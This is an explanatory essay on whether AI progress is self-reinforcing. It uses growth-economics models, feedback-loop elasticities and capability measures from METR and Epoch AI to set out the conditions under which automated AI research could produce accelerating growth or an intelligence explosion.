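# Is AI progress self-reinforcing? Testing growth regimes with short data

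## What it means for progress to feed on itself

Technical progress is self-reinforcing when its results speed up further progress enough that the growth rate rises even without more people, equipment or money. Artificial intelligence may be a current example. The companies that build AI systems now use them to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and several measures of AI capability have risen faster since 2024 than they did before. AI may therefore have begun to accelerate its own progress, but these two facts don't prove it. Self-reinforcement is only one possible cause of a rising growth rate, and either can occur without the other.

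Progress can easily accelerate without feeding on itself. If laboratories buy chips and hire researchers at a quickening pace, capabilities will probably climb faster too, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. One good invention can have the same effect. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four capability measures. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for ordinary language models and a higher, steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. A new way of training models could explain that pattern without a feedback loop.

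The reverse case is harder to spot. Suppose AI makes researchers more productive every year, but the supply of chips starts to grow more slowly. The two effects could cancel, and the chart would show the same steady line as before.

Few outsiders have the evidence needed to identify what caused an observed acceleration. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the AI developer Anthropic. It found benchmark scores growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. That estimate depends on a judgement about what the staff would have achieved without AI, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic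 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. There is less evidence for the industry as a whole. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research they have automated.

### The shapes growth can take

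Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time stays constant. The doubling time is the easiest way to tell growth patterns apart. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 a year takes one year to double, two more to double again and four more to double a third time. Its growth counts as slowing here because each doubling takes longer, even though the quantity keeps rising. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

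Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of year ten. This is hyperbolic growth. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no upper limit, so the curve stays finite at every date but still eventually overtakes any exponential. The philosopher Toby Ord demonstrates this neglected middle ground in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbola can describe a stretch of history well and then stop fitting, just as many exponentials turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve.

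Researchers usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. The curve flattens if the growth rate falls and bends upwards if it rises. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards until it becomes vertical at its final date. On an ordinary scale, even steady exponential growth eventually looks almost vertical, so a steep curve there is poor evidence that the growth rate is rising. An upward bend on the logarithmic scale is better evidence.

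### Feedback loops and their strength

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback loop as a case where a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. It adds that arguably most technologies have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. In AI, Ord lists systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code of later systems. Knowing that AI helps to build AI therefore settles very little unless we also know how much it helps.

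Economists express the strength of a loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Here, the loop starts with the technology level, which is the stock of useful ideas. For AI, this is often algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The elasticity is the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when the technology level rises by 1% and staff, chips and other outside inputs stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the elasticities along each loop and then adding the products.

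The dividing line is one. Take a technology that stands at 100 and gains 10 a year, a growth rate of 10%, and see what has happened by the time it reaches 200:

| Combined strength of the loops | Yearly gain at 200 | Growth rate at 200 | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% | bends towards the horizontal |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | straight line |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1% | bends upwards |

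With a strength of 0.5, the loop is real and useful, since doubling the technology raises the yearly gain by 41%. But the gain rises by a smaller percentage than the technology, so percentage growth slows. Growth reinforces itself only when the strength is above one. In growth equations, this condition is often written as κ > 0, where κ, the net feedback exponent, is the strength minus one.

Many technologies have grown at roughly steady rates for decades. Self-reinforcement alone would produce steady growth only if its strength were exactly one, which would be a coincidence. The usual explanation is that outside inputs have compensated for a strength below one. Cunningham and colleagues note that the estimated strength is well below one in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and that stable growth has required ever more research effort.

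Whether AI progress counts as self-reinforcing depends partly on which inputs are treated as outside the feedback loop. Better AI systems earn revenue, which developers can spend on chips to build still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop too, but their simpler versions hold computing power fixed and count only the loop through research. An analyst who includes the revenue loop could therefore find self-reinforcement at a company where an analyst who holds chips constant finds none, and both could be right.

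### Good's argument and its gap

The idea of a runaway loop in AI goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. Since that machine could do the same, he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

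The first sentence of the argument is hard to fault, but the conclusion needs another premise, because improvements may get harder to find while the designers get better. A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows the missing premise. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI takes over the work of doubling it. After one more two-year doubling, the AI researchers run on machines that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series finishes within four years.

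That holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, researchers who are twice as fast take 1.5 times as long to achieve it, and growth slows even though each generation of designers is better than the one before. If the work only doubles each time, every doubling takes the same time and growth stays exponential. If the work rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters of the time of the last, and the explosion still happens, but after eight years instead of four. Good's argument doesn't show which of these cases is real. Ord points out that Moore's Law, the long-running doubling of computing power, has needed increasing amounts of labour and capital.

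Cunningham and colleagues argue that this debate is confused partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. They define these separately, starting with a feedback loop, the weakest. "R&D automatability" means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ humans, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. "Self-sustaining acceleration", which is equivalent to self-reinforcing growth, means that AI is enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. An "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

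None of these guarantees the next. Even if AI matched human researchers at everything, progress could still peter out if good ideas became scarce fast enough. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns only the strength of the loops, so it could hold while people still do much of the research. The acceleration also need not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of the work until another component, or a natural ceiling, limits overall progress. For example, software that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

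A more physical reason why acceleration need not produce infinite capability by a finite date is that each cycle of the loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. If this time, which Ord calls the generation time, has any minimum, however short, then only finitely many cycles fit in before a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. The doubling time can still shrink towards zero, because each cycle may multiply capability by more than the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up date as the default form of an explosive loop. A researcher who tested only for hyperbolic growth could therefore miss the most likely kind of self-reinforcement.

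### What the measures measure

Two measures of AI capability come up often. The first is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, records how long they take, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

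METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. The tasks used to measure horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length and always failed on another third. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the current tasks are not long enough.

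Models tend to max out any single benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no one test covers a long enough period to show a trend. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that have taken more than one benchmark. Epoch AI calls an ECI score "an abstract number", but it can be related to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues find a relationship across models that implies roughly 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute.

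An ECI of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one with an ECI of 80. Analysts generally treat a straight line as steady progress when they plot ECI on a linear scale or the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. These conventions are reasonable, but a different scale could turn a straight line into a curve. Acceleration is therefore more convincing when it appears on both measures than when it appears on only one.

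The index also lets Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength of the feedback loop. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%. They estimate an increase of about 9% for the period since early 2025, using a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's own staff. The researchers consider that reported gain very likely too high. On these figures, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it is probably getting stronger. They stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

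### False positives and statistical power

Capability scores fluctuate even when the underlying trend is steady, because companies release models irregularly and benchmarks are noisy. Analysts use a statistical test to judge whether a bend in the growth curve is larger than this noise would plausibly produce. They start with a null hypothesis, here that growth is steadily exponential, and calculate how often data at least as bent as the real data would appear if that hypothesis were true. If that probability is below a threshold, commonly 5%, they reject the null hypothesis.

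A false positive occurs when a trend is steady but the test rejects that hypothesis because the noise happened to look like a bend. With a 5% threshold, this happens to one steady trend in twenty. Someone who tests four independent, steady measures has about a 19% chance of finding "acceleration" in at least one.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an analyst wants to keep false positives below 5%. In 20 tosses, the analyst needs at least 15 heads to call the coin biased, which happens only about 13% of the time. In 200 tosses, the analyst needs at least 113 heads, which happens about 86% of the time.

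The same problem affects the one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up, an index it built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. One explanation is that the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a real change of pace.

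## How growth models separate the regimes

The loop strengths in the previous section assume that outside inputs stay the same. In practice they seldom do, because laboratories hire, budgets rise and populations grow. Growth economists therefore use an equation with one term for existing ideas and another for the effort that goes into finding new ones:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is the technology level, R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A increases. The constant θ only sets the units, so the model's behaviour depends on the exponents β and λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this model the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones. Researchers first used it for the productivity of whole economies and have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

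### What the exponents mean

The exponent λ measures how much the number of improvements rises when more people work on a problem at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of improvements. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort produces only 41% more, and it takes four times the effort to produce twice as many. λ can be below 1 because people duplicate each other's work, as when several firms race to patent the same process, or because some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.

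The exponent β describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Its role is clearer in the equation for the growth rate, g, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

g = θ·A^(−β)·R^λ

When β is positive, the same research team produces a smaller percentage improvement each time the technology advances. This is what it means here for ideas to get harder to find. Old ideas can still help a great deal, as they do in the previous section's loop with a strength of 0.5. The strength of this loop is 1 − β, so its β is also 0.5. When β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year and growth is linear. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink as well.

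The value of β also depends on the scale used to measure A. Erdil and colleagues recommend the law only where exponentially growing effort should eventually lead to exponentially growing technology, and they use this condition to help choose between a score, its logarithm and its exponential when the right measure of A isn't obvious. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a fixed number of points corresponds to a fixed multiple of training compute, so the exponential of the score is the more natural choice.

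### Romer's model and Jones's revision

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) in effect set β to 0 and λ to 1. He started from the observation that a design, unlike a machine or a worker, is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once. In his example, a maker of disk drives can double its output by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, without paying for a second design. If it also doubles the design work and gets a drive that holds 30 megabytes instead of 20, its total storage output triples.

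Researchers can all draw on the whole stock of past designs, so an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer a century ago. Romer assumed that a researcher's output rises in exact proportion to this stock. A constant research workforce then sustains exponential growth forever, which economists call fully endogenous growth. Moving more people into research raises the growth rate permanently.

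Unbounded growth in the model depends on this exact proportionality. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly because it kept the algebra simple and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He thought that whether they would eventually run out was an empirical question that this kind of theory couldn't settle.

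Romer also kept the population constant, which hid a consequence of his equation. The growth rate is proportional to research effort, so a research workforce that doubles every twenty years would double the growth rate every twenty years. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a version of the model with β above 0. Research still generates the growth in this version, but economists call it semi-endogenous because the long-run rate depends on quantities they usually take as given, including population growth.

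A one-off expansion of research has different effects in the two models. Under Romer's assumptions, doubling the workforce permanently doubles the growth rate. With a positive β, the growth rate jumps and then drifts back, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the level of technology stays permanently higher. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) works through a simple version with λ = 1, in which the long-run growth rate equals population growth divided by β. With β = 0.5, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. With a constant population, technology keeps improving, but exponential growth can't last.

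### Spreading research over more products

Many economists disliked the conclusion that research policy can't affect long-run growth. A third family of models avoids that conclusion without predicting that a larger research workforce must speed up growth. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) helped found this family. These models are usually called Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products displace old ones.

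Their central assumption is that a bigger economy has more kinds of products, so its researchers are spread over more separate problems. Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products and improve each by 2% a year. If the economy grows tenfold, 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. There are still 10 researchers per product, and each product still improves by 2% a year. In the notation used here, research effort per product replaces R, and β stays at 0. A government that moves a larger share of people into research raises the number of researchers per product, so it can raise growth permanently.

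The result requires the number of products to grow in exact proportion to the population. If the thousand researchers had only 50 products, each product would get 20 researchers and, with λ = 1, improve twice as fast. The accelerating growth of Romer's model would return as the population grew. If there were 200 products, progress on each would slow and eventually fade out. Jones's review shows that long-run growth in income per person would then depend only on population growth, as in the semi-endogenous model, because the increasing variety of products would be its only remaining source.

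Schumpeterian models often include a financial limit on accelerating growth too. An innovator profits only until someone else makes a better product. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that an ever-faster stream of improvements would shorten that period towards zero and remove the reason to invest. In such a model, growth can stay steady even when society has plenty of resources for research, because adding more wouldn't make faster innovation profitable.

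### How the growth rate changes

Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation and differentiating with respect to time gives a rule for the growth rate itself:

d ln g/dt = λ·gR − β·g

Here gR is the growth rate of research effort, and the left side is the percentage rate of change of g. Growing effort pushes g up, and technological progress pulls it down when β is positive.

Suppose effort grows by 20% a year, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. The upward push on the growth rate of technology is then 10% a year. If technology is growing by 10% a year, the downward pull is also 10% and the growth rate stays the same. If technology is growing by 20%, the pull is stronger than the push and the growth rate falls towards 10%. If technology is growing by 5%, the pull is weaker and the growth rate rises towards 10%.

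When both technology and effort grow at constant rates, the economy is on a balanced growth path. The push and the pull are then equal, so λ·gR = β·g, and rearranging gives

g/gR = λ/β = r

The ratio r measures the returns to research. In the example it is 0.5, so each doubling of effort brings half a doubling of technology, an increase of 41%. Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of effort therefore gives a quick estimate of r, but only on or near a balanced path.

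Growth can look self-reinforcing while technology approaches that path. If technology starts growing at 5% a year in this example, its growth rate reaches about 6.7% after seven years and 8% after fourteen. A plot of A on a logarithmic scale would bend upwards for over a decade. Yet ideas get harder to find throughout, and growth would slow at once if research effort stopped growing.

Convergence isn't guaranteed in every version of the model. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an economy in discrete time where old knowledge becomes obsolete. The economy has a single balanced growth path, with a rate set by population growth. But if existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough, the economy can overshoot that path. Discovery becomes so hard that new ideas no longer replace obsolete ones, the stock of knowledge shrinks,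 discovery becomes easier again, and innovation surges. Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, so the result shows what is possible in the model and isn't evidence that real research behaves this way.

### Growth with outside inputs fixed

To find out whether progress reinforces itself, we have to remove the push from outside. If all outside inputs stay fixed, the law becomes

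dA/dt = g0·A·(A/A0)^κ

where A0 and g0 are the technology level and its growth rate at the start. If research effort comes entirely from outside, κ is simply −β. It is then zero in Romer's model and negative in Jones's.

But κ can be higher than −β if better technology increases research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth models predict acceleration in societies where technology limits population. Better farming feeds more people, who have more ideas. AI that does research could create a similar loop without human population growth.

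The equation is easy to solve. Because g = g0·(A/A0)^κ, the growth rate changes by κ per cent whenever A rises by 1%, so d ln g/dt = κ·g. This is the same as saying that 1/g falls by κ every year. Starting from 1/g0, it reaches 1/g0 − κt after t years, which gives

g(t) = g0/(1 − κ·g0·t)

If κ is positive, the denominator shrinks to zero at t = 1/(κ·g0). At this blow-up date both the growth rate and the technology level become infinite. If κ is negative, the denominator grows and the growth rate falls towards zero without ever reaching it. The growth rate stays constant only if κ is exactly zero.

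Doubling times are more intuitive. The doubling time is proportional to 1/g, so when κ is positive it falls linearly over time and reaches zero on the blow-up date. Each doubling takes 2^(−κ) times as long as the one before. In the previous section's example of hyperbolic growth, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so κ is about 0.15.

For a numerical example, take a technology that initially triples every year. Its continuous growth rate, g0, is 1.1 a year, because e^1.1 is about 3.0. The three regimes then look like this:

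| κ | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Growth rate after 5 years | Doubling time after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | ×2.84 | ×7.3 | ×80 | 0.71 | 11.7 months |
| 0 | ×3.00 | ×9.0 | ×245 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| +0.1 | ×3.21 | ×12.0 | ×2,940 | 2.44 | 3.4 months |

After a year, the self-reinforcing technology is only 13% ahead of the one whose growth is slowing, but after five years it is ahead by a factor of 37. The regimes diverge late because the early difference from exponential growth increases with the square of time, from about 1.5% after six months to 6% after a year.

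The gap between the regimes depends on how much A has changed, and time matters only because A changes over time. With κ = 0.1, the growth rate doubles only once A has risen 1,024-fold, which takes about four and a half years here but would take centuries in an economy initially growing by 2% a year. After a hundred years, that economy's growth rate would be about 1.7%, 2% or 2.5% with the same three values of κ.

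Mathematicians call a condition like κ = 0 a knife edge, because the slightest departure from it eventually changes the outcome completely. It can still be a useful approximation. With κ = 0.001 and the same starting rate, the blow-up date is 909 years away, and the curve would look exponential until late in that period. Jones similarly allows that Romer's model should fit the data reasonably well if β is close enough to zero.

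### Why infinity is not a forecast

In the example with κ = 0.1, the blow-up date comes after about 9.1 years. At nine years, a little over a month before that date, the technology would already have improved by a factor of 10^20. No measure of efficiency is likely to stay meaningful over such a range. The model reaches infinity because the power law applies the same κ at every level of technology, even far beyond the levels researchers have observed.

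A small change to the formula removes the blow-up. Suppose the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the technology level, so that g = g0·(1 + κ·ln(A/A0)). For small improvements, this is almost identical to the power law. With the same starting rate and κ = 0.1, A multiplies by 3.20 in the first year instead of 3.21. But the growth rate now rises by 11% a year and stays finite at every date. On the day when the power law reaches infinity, A is about 29 million times its starting level under the logarithmic formula, and its growth rate is 3.0. It would be hard to tell from the first year's data which of the two formulas applies.

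Scarce inputs can also change the regime. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy whose machines can build more machines, so that output grows faster than exponentially as technology improves. If production also needs land, and the supply of land is fixed, growth becomes exponential and has no blow-up date. It could still be very fast, since full automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold if land receives only 5% of income. Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive growth" by a finite threshold, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%.

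### Why growth data need effort data

Two research programmes could each triple their software efficiency every year, one with constant research effort and the other by doubling its effort annually. Their efficiency charts would be identical, but the first fits β = 0 and the second, if λ is 1, implies a β of about 0.63. The difference would appear if both froze their effort. The first would keep tripling its efficiency every year, while the second's annual growth would fall from 200% to about 92% after one year and 28% after five.

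Steady growth implies only that λ·gR and β·g are equal. Without data on effort, we can't tell whether effort is constant and ideas are getting no harder to find, effort is growing and ideas are getting harder to find, or the technology is self-reinforcing but researchers are leaving at a rate that exactly offsets this.

An accelerating curve has the same problem. In the logarithmic formula above, the growth rate rises by 11% a year because the technology feeds back on itself. Romer's equation gives exactly the same curve if the technology has κ = 0 and research effort grows by 11% a year, so more years of data on A would never distinguish the two explanations.

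Effort data remove only some of this ambiguity. If growth has been steady while effort rose, either β is positive or the extra researchers have been spread over more products. Telling these apart also requires data on the number of products. On a balanced path, growth rates identify only the ratio of λ to β. Trammell and Korinek point out that estimates of this ratio can't show whether both exponents are high or both low. In the extreme case where both are zero, growth continues at the same rate whatever the research effort.

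If effort grows by 6% a year and technology by 2%, r is one third. These rates fit both λ = 1 with β = 3 and λ = 0.1 with β = 0.3. If research effort then suddenly doubles and resumes its usual growth, the higher exponents imply that technological growth jumps from 2% to 4% and that most of the increase disappears within a few decades. The lower exponents imply a rise to only about 2.1%, which fades over centuries. In both cases, the technology level ends up 26% higher than it would have been without the doubling. To tell the two pairs of exponents apart, a researcher needs a period in which effort changed abruptly, or at least grew at varying rates.

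The law has three unknown parameters, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating them takes at least three periods of data on both effort and technological growth, and more if the data are noisy. The estimate also depends on whose effort is counted. For chess programs, it could be the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group can grow much faster because it starts smaller, and using it would then give a lower r for the same record of progress.

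## What changes when AI does part of the research

If AI systems do some of the research, better technology raises research effort and κ can be higher than −β, as the previous section noted. To find out how much higher, suppose that R is proportional to A^ε. The exponent ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when the technology level rises by 1% and the numbers of people and chips stay the same. Putting this into the growth law gives

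dA/dt = constant · A^(1−β) · A^(λε)

Dividing by A leaves a growth rate proportional to A^(λε−β), so

κ = λε − β

λε measures how much AI labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Because r = λ/β, progress reinforces itself when r·ε is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. If doubling the technology level raises effort by 41%, ε is 0.5 and κ is −0.2, so growth slows. If it doubles effort, ε is 1 and κ is +0.1, the same value as in the previous section's example of self-reinforcing growth.

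### Full automation with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so ε is 1. Then κ = λ − β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depends on this condition. Eth and Davidson wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. In a software intelligence explosion, better software keeps speeding up progress while the hardware stays the same.

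Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* expresses the condition in doublings. Growth stays exponential if efficiency (A) doubles exactly once whenever total research input to date doubles. The total matters because, with λ = 1, integrating the growth law shows that A^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far. Once that total is large, doubling it doubles A r times. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much research as the last. With r = 2, efficiency quadruples, so four times as many AI researchers finish the next doubling in half the time. With r = 1, there are twice as many researchers, and they take just as long. With r = 0.5, there are only 1.41 times as many, and they take 41% longer.

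Automation could also cause a one-off jump in the growth rate. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If effort rises a hundredfold and λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises tenfold at once, whatever the value of r. With β = 0.6, r is 0.83, so the growth rate then starts to fall. It falls slowly because κ is only −0.1, and A has to improve by a factor of ten billion before growth is back to its old rate. So if r is slightly below 1, growth can't keep accelerating, but there could still be a very long burst of fast progress.

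Ord derives the same condition but uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, his r is 1.1 while λ/β is 1.2, but both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because A measures how much AI labour the chips can supply, not how intelligent each system is. AI systems could also work on their own intelligence, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

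Before full automation, ε is smaller. If human and AI researchers were interchangeable, ε would equal AI's share of the total effort. With AI supplying 20% of the effort, a 1% gain in efficiency would raise the total by 0.2%. Progress would become self-reinforcing once AI's share passed 1/r, which is 83% if r is 1.2 and 50% if r is 2. AI could therefore do a third of a laboratory's research while growth was still slowing, and growth could speed up later as AI's share rose, without any change in λ or β.

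### Three quantities a laboratory could measure

A better training method produces a more capable model, and that model then makes research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues divide ε along these lines, so the condition r·ε > 1 becomes

returns to research × effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

Estimating r, the returns to research, requires the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this by averaging the growth rates of human researchers, chips used for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. If staff account for 40% of the budget and grow by 10% a year, while chips account for the rest and grow by 20%, effort grows by about 16%. This method assumes that all three inputs interact with existing knowledge in the same way. That assumption allows data on human research to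 inform predictions about AI research.

Effort's response to capability is the percentage increase in effective research effort when a model becomes 1% more capable. Capability's response to efficiency is the percentage by which capability improves when training becomes 1% more efficient with the same chips. If these responses are 2 and 0.3, and r is 1.5, the product of all three is 0.9, which is below 1, so acceleration can't sustain itself. If better research agents raise effort's response to 2.5, the product rises above 1, to 1.125, and acceleration can sustain itself.

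The product of the two responses doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. On a scale that doubles the percentage change in every score, capability's response doubles and effort's response halves. This is useful for the condition for accelerating efficiency, since there is no agreed way to measure capability, but whether capability itself accelerates still depends on the scale.

### When only part of AI progress accelerates

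The loop requires only the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that determine AI's effect on the wider economy. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles, but a 1% gain in efficiency now improves broad capabilities by only 0.2%, down from 0.5%. Broad capabilities then grow a fifth more slowly than before, even though the research loop is accelerating.

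A narrow acceleration could happen if computers already outperform people at optimising algorithms but a lack of data holds them back elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this clean division is a strong simplification. They think the acceleration could plausibly include much of mathematics and coding, where answers are relatively easy to check, and might eventually spread to other work.

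The loop can also weaken because AI improves only part of the work, which produces the growth spurts described in the first section. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that process uses reduces the total from 100 units to 75, so overall efficiency rises by 33%. A second halving raises it by another 20%, and a third by 11%. Even if AI reduced that process's use to zero, overall efficiency would be only twice its starting level. Progress would speed up again only if AI also began to improve the other process.

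Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research more where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, than where they are hard to verify, such as designing new architectures. So the kind of research that AI speeds up matters, as well as the average speedup.

### Technologies that improve one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software research as part of a network of fields, where research and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

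The general condition involves a matrix, a square table of elasticities. Here is an invented example with two technologies, software and chips:

| A 1% improvement in | Raises software's yearly gain by | Raises chips' yearly gain by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If either technology were frozen, growth in the other would slow, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. But suppose software improves by 4% and chips by 3%. Software's yearly gain then rises by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4%, and chips' by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3%. Each gain rises by 1.1 times as much as the technology itself, so both growth rates increase. This factor of 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when this eigenvalue is above 1.

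For two technologies that can't accelerate alone, the condition simplifies to requiring that the product of the cross-effects exceed the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the shortfalls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the condition is met. If both cross-effects were half as strong, their product would be 0.03, below 0.06. The dominant eigenvalue would then fall to about 0.93, and growth in both technologies would eventually slow.

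Fairly weak links can therefore have large effects. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a blow-up within six years. The matrix can also include the revenue loop from the first section, which could in principle sustain acceleration without a loop through algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

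*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies similar mathematics to competing laboratories. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, as the extra research productivity that a small improvement produces, divided by the productivity lost because further progress is harder. In the notation used here, it equals r·ε. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.25 from progress at each of the other two. The group's number is then 1.1. An auditor who examined only one laboratory's internal loop would find it below the threshold of 1, even though the group as a whole was above it.

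### Why capability and efficiency are both needed

In all these models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would plausibly match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes AI's capability, the share of tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, how much research work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

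The tasks are complements, which means that plentiful work on some of them can't fully make up for a shortage on others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and higher values below 1 allow some replacement. With σ = 0.5, Tadepalli's formula gives these amounts of research, as multiples of what the human researchers could do alone:

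| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 |

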